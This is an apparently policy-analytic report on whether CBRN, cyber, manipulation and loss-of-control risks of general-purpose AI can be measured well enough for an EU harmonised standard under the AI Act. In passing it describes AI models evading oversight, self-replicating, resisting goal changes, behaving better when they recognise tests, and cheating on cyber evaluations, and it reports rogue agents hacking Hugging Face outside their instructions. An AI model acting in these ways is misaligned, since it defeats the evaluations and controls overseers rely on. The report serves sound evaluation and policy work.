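# Which AI systemic risks can be measured well enough for a standard: biological, cyber, manipulation and loss of control

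## The four risks and what a European standard would do

The European Union published the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in July 2024, and the Act takes effect in stages until August 2028. Most of its rules apply to AI systems with a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and its strictest part applies only to the most capable of them. Providers of these most capable models must test for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the Union. A code of practice whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

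A toy manufacturer can usually test a product by following a European standard, and EU law then presumes that the product complies. Providers of general-purpose AI models have no such standard. Whether a committee could write one now depends a good deal on how well anyone can measure the four risks. The evidence may not support the common ranking, which treats tests for biological and cyber risks as fairly mature and tests for manipulation and loss of control as well behind. How much the ranking matters depends on what the law requires.

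### What Article 55 asks for

Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Other points in Article 55(1) require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

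The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which excludes dangers that much weaker models pose to the same degree. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that others build on it.

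The Act requires testing protocols to be standardised and to reflect the state of the art, but it is hard to do both. A protocol becomes standardised when people agree on it and stop changing it, while the state of the art in testing AI models changes within months. The Act names no protocol that meets both requirements.

The closest answer is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" for short) covers systemic risk. The chapter's glossary makes the tension in Article 55 even clearer. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research beyond best practice. A standards committee works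 by consensus, so it will tend to write down best practice.

The Code has detailed requirements for how to run an evaluation. Results must be valid and reproducible. Signatories must practise elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time, and must do it at least as well as the criminals or states they are worried about could. Where appropriate, evaluators get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also get enough time, and for most risks the Code treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the provider has searched for evaluators and found none. But the provider chooses the biology questions or hacking exercises and defines the risk tiers that trigger extra safeguards.

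### The four specified risks

Signatories have to search for systemic risks of any kind. Four they must always assess, and the Code defines them as follows.

- **CBRN.** Risks from enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to get started, or significantly increasing the damage they could do, at any stage from design to use.
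- **Cyber offence.** Risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Lower barriers and greater impact count here too. The examples are automated discovery of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), generation of exploits (code that uses them), and the running and scaling of attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", where the targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition puts particular weight on conversations with several turns and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.
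- **Loss of control.** Risks that arise when people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off. Possible origins include misalignment (a mismatch between what the model pursues and what people intend), deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and the autonomous building of other AI systems.

### Capability, propensity and uplift

Arguments about measuring these risks often go wrong because people use one word, "dangerous", for three properties that need different tests.

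*Capability* is what a model can do when it is properly prompted, equipped and given enough computing time. If a model fails a test after a careless prompt, or without the right tools or enough computing time, the failure is very weak evidence that it lacks the capability. This is why the Code devotes so much space to elicitation.

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do when it could act in more than one way. Nearly every driver can keep to the speed limit, but some may not do so on an empty road at night. A visible speed camera is a poor way to find out which ones, because drivers may slow down when they see it. Evaluators have a similar problem, because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

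*Uplift* is how much better people perform with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A taxi driver in her first week might need 50 minutes for a trip with a paper map and 30 with a satnav, an uplift of 20 minutes. A colleague who has driven the same streets for twenty years would gain nothing from the satnav. Uplift therefore depends on the tool, the user and the alternative, and measuring it requires a comparison group that uses the alternative.

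The Code lists fourteen capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. Its glossary doesn't define uplift, but the risk definitions rely on the idea, most obviously for CBRN, where lowering a barrier means making it lower than it would be without the model. A model might answer every question in a virology exam but add nothing for a trained virologist with a good library. Another might perform well below an expert but still help a novice past a step where they would have given up. A capability score is therefore evidence about CBRN risk, but it can overstate or understate that risk.

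The definition of cyber offence makes the same comparison, so strictly speaking it also depends on uplift, but its examples are of automation. When a model finds the flaw and writes the exploit by itself, the attacker's own skill matters less, and what the model can do comes close to what its user can do. A capability test therefore measures the actual risk more closely here than in biology, at least while someone still has to do the laboratory work by hand. This may be the best reason to expect cyber offence to be easier to measure.

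The risk of manipulation depends on a capability that can be observed only through its effects on other people. An exploit either works on the target machine or fails, whereas a persuasive message works to some degree, on some readers, for some length of time. Uplift also matters, meaning how much more a model lets propagandists and fraudsters achieve than they long did without one. Propensity matters when a model manipulates people without being asked to, and the Code lists a tendency to manipulate or deceive as a propensity.

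Loss of control differs from the other three risks because it doesn't require anyone to want the harm. The other definitions all begin with risks from "enabling" something, which means a person wants the harm and the model helps. Uplift is therefore mostly irrelevant to loss of control. Evaluators would need to know whether the model could escape oversight, copy itself or resist correction, and also whether it would. These questions need separate evidence, since a model may be able to switch off its own monitoring but never do so, or may try and fail. A standard for this risk would need a way to measure propensity, which a standard for biological misuse could largely do without.

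A single incident can involve more than one of these risks. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned of incidents like the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents. The agents needed offensive cyber capability to break in, but they were also acting outside their instructions, which is a matter of propensity and so of loss of control. Anyone drafting a standard for cyber offence alone would have to decide how much of such an incident it covers.

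### From a Commission request to the Official Journal

The Commission requests European standards from other bodies rather than writing them itself. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) divides the process into six steps, starting with the request. The request names the parts of the law that the standards should cover, sets a delivery date, and needs approval from representatives of the national governments. For AI, the Commission sends the request to CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. Both are independent of the EU institutions, and in 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

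National standards bodies then send experts to the committee's working groups to draft the standard. CEN and CENELEC don't pay these experts, and a draft moves forward only by consensus. Commission officials attend as observers and advisers. Confidentiality rules forbid the experts to disclose working drafts. This has long drawn criticism, which has now reached the EU's own watchdog, the European Ombudsman (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

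A complete draft then goes out for enquiry, in which the national bodies comment and vote. After revision, it goes to a formal vote. Countries often want opposite changes. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group that cannot settle a dispute may leave the disputed material out, and the standard may then cover less than the Commission asked for. Methods for measuring manipulation could be left out in this way. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. In the sixth step, the Commission checks the text against its request and the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The document becomes a harmonised standard in the full legal sense only when it is cited there.

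What a standard contains depends on the field. For lead in food, experts can set a laboratory test and a limit in parts per million, and people who know no toxicology can apply both. Pouget and colleagues, who give this example, think the current AI standards are unlikely to contain such numbers, because AI products are too varied and nobody has decades of experience with them. They expect the standards to contain procedures that need expert judgement to carry out.

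### What the presumption adds to the Code

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. The amended Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, extends this presumption to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, to the extent that the standard covers the obligation. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about standards. Standards remain voluntary, and a provider may instead argue from the text of the law.

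Signing the Code brings less than following a European standard would. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Both the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. However, its opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Code is legally only guidance on how to meet an obligation, so following it gives no presumption of compliance.

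Suppose a provider tests a model for biological risk, finds little and releases it, but the AI Office thinks the test was too easy. If the provider had fully followed a harmonised standard, the Office would have to show a breach. If it had followed the Code instead, it could cite the Code in its defence, but the Office could still ask whether the test was rigorous enough, because the Code requires rigour without specifying the test. The quality of measurement therefore matters more for a standard than for guidance, since a weak test in a harmonised standard protects the providers who use it as well as misleading them.

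### Where things stand in December 2026

The European Commission made its one request for AI Act standards in May 2023 and amended it in June 2025. The Commission lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, such as safety components in regulated products or systems for listed sensitive uses like biometrics. None covers evaluating general-purpose models for systemic risk.

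Even that work has run late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures they took that October. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at enquiry could skip the formal vote. The two bodies adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It was published in October, when the rest were still in development.

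Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported on 10 November 2025 that the Commission was holding back standards for general-purpose models until it had tried out the Code, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. Article 40 requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models it adds "as applicable", which seems to leave room for this delay.

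No later request has appeared. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, states that the Commission had not issued one. The Commission must consult the AI Board and an advisory forum of outside stakeholders before issuing a request. Both met in mid-November, and the meeting summaries in Uuk mention enforcement, regulatory sandboxes and rules of procedure, but no draft request.

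The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, did not change course either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to request more standards, but these are to help high-risk systems comply with the AI Act and older product laws together. It also removes the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, a binding legal measure. The Commission now publishes an assessment of a code's adequacy instead, and providers may rely on a code that passes. The recitals justify removing the power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so the legislation now states a difference between the Code and a standard that readers previously had to infer.

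The Omnibus also treats missing standards differently for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Legislators cited the delay in standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, but they did not postpone the obligations of general-purpose model providers. Those obligations have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November, the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. The AI Office can therefore enforce the duty to use standardised protocols, although no European standard supplies any.

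It will probably stay that way for some years. The high-risk request took a little over three years to produce its first finished standard. At that pace, a request issued in January 2027 would produce its first standard in early 2030, close to the date in Bertuzzi's report. The Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four and to let interim outputs support conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If that became law, a partly finished standard could help to show conformity earlier.

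## Three answers: standardise some risks now, wait on all, or write one standard for all

The Commission has not yet requested a standard for evaluating general-purpose models, so its contents are still undecided. There are three main options. A committee could standardise tests for cyber and biological risk now and leave manipulation and loss of control to guidance. The Commission could instead wait on all four risks and rely on the Code in the meantime. Or a committee could write one standard for all four that sets out how to run and document a good evaluation without prescribing particular tests.

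Suppose a provider is about to release a model that writes exploits well and is unusually persuasive. If the EU had standardised tests for cyber risk but not for persuasion, the provider would run the standard's cyber tests, gain a presumption of conformity for that part of its assessment, and follow the Code for persuasion. If the Commission had waited to standardise any of the risks, the provider would follow the Code for both and have no presumption for either. Under one standard for all risks, the provider would choose its own test for each risk, show that both tests met the same quality requirements, and gain the presumption for both.

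Published support for these options is uneven. The Commission's policy is reportedly to wait on all the risks. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) come close to proposing one standard for all of them in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. The case for standardising only some risks now has to be pieced together from premises that different people have stated, mostly while arguing about something else.

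### Standardise cyber and biological testing now

A split would make test results comparable for at least two of the risks. Under the AI Act, the provider, the AI Office and independent experts working for the Office may all evaluate the same model, and their results are hard to combine if each tests differently. Paskov and colleagues collect evidence that rewording the questions or changing the structure of a test can produce substantially different results. So can fine-tuning, a new prompt or better scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. On one set of science questions, scores were noisy across ten runs even though the wording and structure stayed the same.

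If one provider reports a 40% success rate on its own hacking exercises and another reports 60% on different ones, the AI Office can't tell from these numbers which model would help an attacker more. It would have a much better idea if a standard fixed the exercises, tools, number of attempts and computing time. Different teams can already run evaluations on Inspect, a platform from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Vivaria, a platform from the evaluation organisation METR. Paskov and colleagues regard these platforms as a starting point.

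Another argument is legal certainty. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the Commission's specification for tests that diagnose conditions like HIV or SARS-CoV-2. The specification sets how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, what to record, and what score the test must reach, so manufacturers know in advance what counts as a pass. Pouget and Zuhdi warn against repeating the problems of the EU's data protection law, where unclear requirements and the resulting costs fell disproportionately on small and medium-sized companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also presents legal certainty as a main benefit of harmonised standards.

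The medical comparison works better for the procedure than for the pass mark. A laboratory can check an HIV test on blood samples known to be positive, but nobody has a comparable collection of AI models whose real danger is known. A committee could probably agree on how many times to run a cyber test and what to record well before it could justify a score above which a model is dangerous. Even without a pass mark, a standard would settle many choices that providers now make for themselves.

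The argument against holding back methods that are ready comes from regulatory theory. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles and moving towards rules over time, but adds that the right level of detail can differ between requirements and that some requirements could already be rules. One of its examples is a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol.

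They use that example to explain what a rule is and don't claim that any such protocol is ready. But their reasoning about requirements also applies easily to risks. If cyber testing can support a rule and manipulation testing can't, giving both the same vague principle makes the standard less certain on cyber risk without improving it on manipulation. The need for consensus makes this worse, because in a single project, experts who agree on how to score an exploit might have to wait for others to agree on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

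Narrow standards are also easier to write well. Pouget and Zuhdi advise the European standards bodies to define exactly which technologies and uses each AI standard covers, because a test made for chatbots may be useless for image recognition in cars. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), other researchers drafted passages on general-purpose AI that a committee could insert directly into a safety standard. They left out text under third-party copyright, which can stop a committee from reusing a passage.

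The Code also leaves room for a partial standard. According to a recital in the text that Zacherl reproduces, signatories may be able to rely on international standards "to the extent they cover" the chapter's provisions. Signatories could therefore use a cyber standard for the provisions it covers and continue to follow the Code for the rest.

The European Commission has already put cyber first in planning who will test AI models. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, promises support in 2027 for an EU capacity to evaluate AI models that "must include cybersecurity". The plan names biology as another area where capabilities are growing and people could misuse them. It puts cyber first because the threat is urgent and Europe has strong specialists, and doesn't claim that cyber tests are more accurate than others. But a committee drafting a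 cyber standard would need the people this plan is meant to bring together.

### Wait on all four

In late 2024, Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, explained why the committee had nothing on generative AI. Hallensleben (2025) writes in *Generative AI and international standardization* that work on standards in a new field usually starts only once research and development are reasonably mature and stable. Generative AI had not reached that point because the most advanced work was still changing extremely fast. A standard takes years to write, so a test chosen at the start may give regulators very little information by the time they can use it.

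Hallensleben thought the capabilities of large models might have started to level off. They have kept rising since, and the Commission's action plan now says the most advanced models mark a shift in cybersecurity. This makes his argument from instability stronger today than when he made it.

He also points to a shortage of available experts. Most of those a committee would need worked for companies such as OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic, which were competing for a fast-growing market and didn't make standards work a priority for their engineers. JTC 21 had more than 40 projects at the time, and none addressed the specifics of generative AI.

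Hallensleben was explaining a delay, though, not recommending one. His list of possible future standards begins with test methods and performance metrics for generative models, and he expects many standards in the coming years. He also treats generative AI as a whole and doesn't discuss the four risks. Someone who favours standardising only some risks now could accept his condition for starting work and argue that cyber testing now meets it.

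A more recent paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. The paper has 29 authors, and Ziosi was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It does not rank risks. It also warns that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers have barely explored, so a short list of complaints about a test is not evidence that the test is mature.

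A premature standard could do harm as well as waste effort. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's tests of Llama 3, which measured how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content. The tests did not account for users who remove the model's safeguards, which they can do cheaply through fine-tuning. The results may have been accurate for the model as Meta released it, but they were a poor guide to what people could do with it. If a harmonised standard had included that test, passing it would have protected the provider.

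A good test can become unreliable if its questions leak into training data, because a model may then score well from having seen the answers. Even heavy testing can miss rare failures. Pouget and Zuhdi note that driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise still had unacceptable accidents after more than a million miles of evaluation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a system in which regulators approve frontier models, considers an effective certification plan unlikely without significant advances in evaluation science. Approval demands more of a test than a presumption that regulators can rebut does, but both depend on the test measuring the right thing.

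Waiting would also let the Commission base standards on feedback from the Code, as Bertuzzi reports it plans to do. *From Code to Compliance*, a 2025 policy brief by Prović and Lisa Soder for the think tank Interface, argues that providers' risk reports and incident logs under the Code might form the first empirical record of how these companies manage risk, which could reveal "which risk assessments prove predictive". Prović worked at the AI Office but was not writing on its behalf.

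No test can supply that kind of evidence by itself. If a provider concludes before release that its model would add little to what criminals can already do, incident reports over the following year could support or undermine that conclusion. The AI Office has started to discuss this kind of comparison with signatories. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that a meeting on 17 July 2026 covered how information from real-world use could complement evaluations done before release. The record will grow slowly, however. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules, and a year without a biological attack is very weak evidence that a biological test works.

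Finally, the standards bodies have little spare capacity. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the existing request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. A later issue, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), records that Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Slides from the Council of the European Union add that these standards are the first of their kind and that consensus takes time. A new request from the Commission could presumably take priority, but the shortage of experts would remain.

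### Write one standard for all four

The Code already applies the same quality requirements to tests for every systemic risk. An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate within the test. Providers can show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. The evaluation must also have external validity, which is the degree to which the result predicts what happens outside the test. Providers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. Finally, the evaluation must be reproducible, meaning that another team using the same method and conditions gets the same result. Providers can demonstrate this by giving the AI Office their data and code.

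These requirements work for different kinds of tests. A provider might have to explain that nobody was defending the target network in a hacking exercise, or that the participants in a persuasion experiment were paid volunteers who read a single message. The Code lists many acceptable methods, including question sets, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of human uplift, but it doesn't require any one of them. A common standard could do the same, so a committee would not have to rewrite it whenever researchers invented a better test.

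The Code also has ways of dealing with weak measurements. Evaluators normally need a doctorate, a published test method or three years of relevant experience, but in a new field equivalent experience is enough. A provider that can't find qualified outside evaluators must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Its safety margin must also allow for the possibility that testing did not bring out the model's full ability. Poor measurement therefore calls for more caution under the Code, while a split would use it as a reason to leave a risk out of the standard.

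The Code's rules on risk tiers conflict with the common ranking. Providers must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities for all four specified risks, though for other systemic risks they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Signatories have therefore already agreed to set measurable tiers for manipulation and loss of control. Their agreement is good evidence that they were willing to make this promise, but weaker evidence that these risks can be measured. The tiers may leave out propensity, which matters greatly for loss of control, and a provider may express its final risk estimate as a word such as "moderate".

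Supporters of a common standard can also appeal to precaution. One of the Code's recitals recognises the importance of the precautionary principle, especially for systemic risks where the available data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". It would be odd to invoke precaution because a risk is poorly understood and then leave it out of the standard for the same reason. But the recital says only that providers should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. It doesn't mention standards, and someone who prefers to wait could also cite precaution as a reason not to give providers legal protection for weak tests.

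Among named writers, Paskov and colleagues come closest to supporting this approach. They want all evaluations of general-purpose models to meet the Code's three requirements and a fourth, portability, meaning that different organisations can easily run the same evaluation on their own equipment. They suggest that standards could specify sample sizes and statistical tests, require evidence that a model was not trained on the test questions, and require evaluators to document how they prompted and equipped the model.

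But they would give the job to a taskforce of independent researchers within one of the AI Act's own advisory bodies, rather than to CEN and CENELEC, because they think rigid standards could hold back better evaluations. The taskforce could update its requirements quickly, but these would count only as guidance unless a harmonised standard adopted them. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter also want requirements to be kept up to date. They call the chapter a possible "starting point for global standards" and recommend regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

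A common standard would also suit the way standards committees already work. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that EU standards usually avoid hard normative questions, and how much risk society should accept is one of the hardest. Pouget and Zuhdi found that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds even for risks to fundamental rights, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. International committees organise some of their work on AI testing by method. The ETUC newsletter lists separate documents on red teaming (adversarial testing) and verification.

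The main difficulty is that CEN and CENELEC want requirements to be "objectively verifiable", as Pouget and Zuhdi point out. An inspector can easily check whether a provider ran a test 50 times, but needs expert judgement to decide whether the test resembles a real attack. A provider could run an easy test with excellent statistics, document it carefully, and claim the presumption of conformity. Another difficulty is that the disagreements Ziosi and colleagues describe concern the process of managing risk, so a committee can't assume that everyone agrees on that process.

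### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement is about what has to be mature before a standard can be written. Hallensleben would wait for the technology to be stable, which, taken literally, could postpone standards for as long as AI keeps progressing. Standardising some risks now requires only a stable test procedure. A cyber standard, for example, could replace old exercises while keeping the same rules for running and scoring them. A single standard for all the risks requires even less, only agreement on what makes an evaluation good, but that agreement would have to be precise enough for an inspector to use.

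The evidence on each risk also matters more to some answers than to others. Standardising some risks now makes sense only if cyber and biological tests are better than the rest. If manipulation tests were as good as biological ones, the split would be in the wrong place. The case for waiting on all the risks would fail if even one had a test good enough for a standard. Writing one standard for all depends less on how the risks rank, but it would achieve little for a risk that no existing test could measure well enough. A single score for each risk's tests is probably not enough, because a test can give the same result every time and still predict little about the real world.

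The law may also limit the choice. Article 55 sets one general duty to evaluate models, not a separate duty for each of the four risks, so someone would have to decide whether a standard on cyber offence can cover part of it. Splitting the risks might also change where providers focus their testing. Hallensleben found that AI companies had little interest in sending engineers to standards committees, but the prospect of a presumption of conformity would give them a strong reason to attend and to argue for tests that their own models would pass.

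## What makes a measurement mature enough for a standard

Six criteria cover most of what a committee has to ask about a test before writing it into a standard. No law or standard lists them together. Two come directly from the Code, and the other four draw on advice for evaluators and on how older industries manage risk.

### Six criteria

Suppose a committee wants to standardise a test of how well AI models write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. It first needs *an agreed definition of what the test measures*. One laboratory might ask reviewers how convincing the emails are, another count clicks, and a third count stolen passwords. A model could do well on one measure and badly on another.

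NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, state what they leave out, and score each skill separately. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. The document also warns that automatic grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, which in the phishing test might be spelling.

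The phishing score would lack *internal validity* if an AI grader gave longer emails higher scores just for their length, so NAAIMES says evaluators should check AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample. The score would also be unreliable if evaluators tuned their prompts on the same scenarios they later used for the final score. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning prompts on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final score. Models can also exploit loopholes in a test, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

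*Reproducibility* would require a second laboratory to find roughly the same click rate. Companies that host a model may compress it or limit how much text it can read at once, so two laboratories can test nominally the same model and get different results. Some variation remains even when evaluators set the model's randomness setting to zero.

Reproducibility can also conflict with elicitation. Scores are easy to compare when every model gets the same prompt, but a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. NAAIMES wants evaluators to score all models in the same way, but lets them adapt the prompts when testing what a model is capable of. A standard for dangerous capabilities would probably have to specify the effort that goes into finding good prompts, such as working hours and computing budget, but not the prompts themselves.

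The committee also needs *a human or other reference point*. A 12% click rate on a model's emails would be alarming if emails by human fraudsters got 3%, but much less so if they got 20%. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers use several different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase. If every release raises the click rate by one percentage point, no single release looks much worse than the last, but after ten releases the rate has risen by ten points.

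*A supported link from score to harm* is probably the hardest criterion. If a new model doubles the click rate on phishing emails, thefts may not double, because spam filters stop some emails and banks block some payments. Someone has to trace the steps from email to loss and find evidence for each. Ziosi and colleagues sketch these steps for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. A model collects email addresses, writes the malicious software and drafts convincing messages. Each task takes less time and skill, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and small companies lose more money.

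Finally, the test needs *a threshold that stays informative as models improve*. The committee might set the threshold at the click rate of an average fraudster, but this would distinguish between new models only until all of them exceeded it. A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score so highly that evaluators can't use it to tell them apart.

### What the Code's quality rule leaves open

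Appendix 3.1 of the Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary sets a high bar for internal validity, requiring results to be "as accurate as scientifically possible" within the test setting.

This rule directly covers internal validity and reproducibility, but it only partly covers the link between a score and harm. External validity, as the glossary defines it, concerns how the model behaves outside the test, but harm also depends on what attackers, defenders and victims do. The Code deals with that in separate measures, which require "state-of-the-art" methods for modelling and estimating risk but don't name any.

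Providers can also largely choose how to show that a test is good. The glossary suggests methods such as measuring statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real effect) and hiding information that could bias human graders. But it requires none of them, and it allows the evidence for validity to differ between risks. Instead of having an independent team repeat a test, a provider may give the AI Office its data and code. That makes it possible to repeat the test, but it isn't evidence that the result would be the same.

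The Code doesn't define what a score for persuasion or hacking should measure. Providers must compare scores with human baselines only "where applicable". They also set their own risk tiers. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers, but the provider decides where to put that tier and how to justify it.

The Code's closest equivalent to a common pass mark is a comparison between models. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one, and so skip outside evaluation, if the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks and the provider sees no other sign of greater risk. The older model may have been released before the Code existed, if the provider knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison therefore requires no evidence of what any particular score means for public safety.

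### What public benchmarks cover

Providers who choose their own tests might start with public benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (*Bench-2-CoP*, 2025) checked how many of these questions relate to the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, selected five widely used benchmarks, excluding pure coding and mathematics tests, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

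An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question. The researchers had first compared three models with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini's labels matched the experts' most closely. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the four risks and added up the questions.

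| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

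Nearly all of the manipulation count comes from questions that the researchers linked to hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) or social bias, so its large lead in these figures is weak evidence against the common ranking. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, where a wrong answer counted as a hallucination even though it does not show that a model manipulates people. The 88.2% also adds up labels, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice.

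Loss of control is thinly covered. Of the 844 questions on it, 813 concern misalignment, and these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. They measure whether a model can describe good behaviour, which is very weak evidence of how it would behave.

The low figures for biology and cyber offence cover only the most commonly reported public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues set out to study those, so they left out specialised and confidential tests. Their survey lists a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but it isn't among the six benchmarks they analysed. AISI had also already published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. The study is good evidence that a provider can't meet the Code by reporting the usual benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about whether better tests exist. The percentages also depend on the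 researchers' judgement, because the Code doesn't specify which capabilities contribute to which risk.

### What evaluators agree on

NAAIMES has tried to establish what government evaluators agree on. Its first statement, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, appeared on 12 February 2026, after a meeting in San Diego the previous December. It lists eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should:

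- state the purpose of a test in advance;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them;
- match the set-up to the purpose;
- check the quality of their results;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- strengthen validity, for instance by giving uncertainty estimates;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is good laboratory practice, and a committee could turn much of it into requirements an inspector can check. The US measurement and standards agency, NIST (2026), describes the consensus as preliminary.

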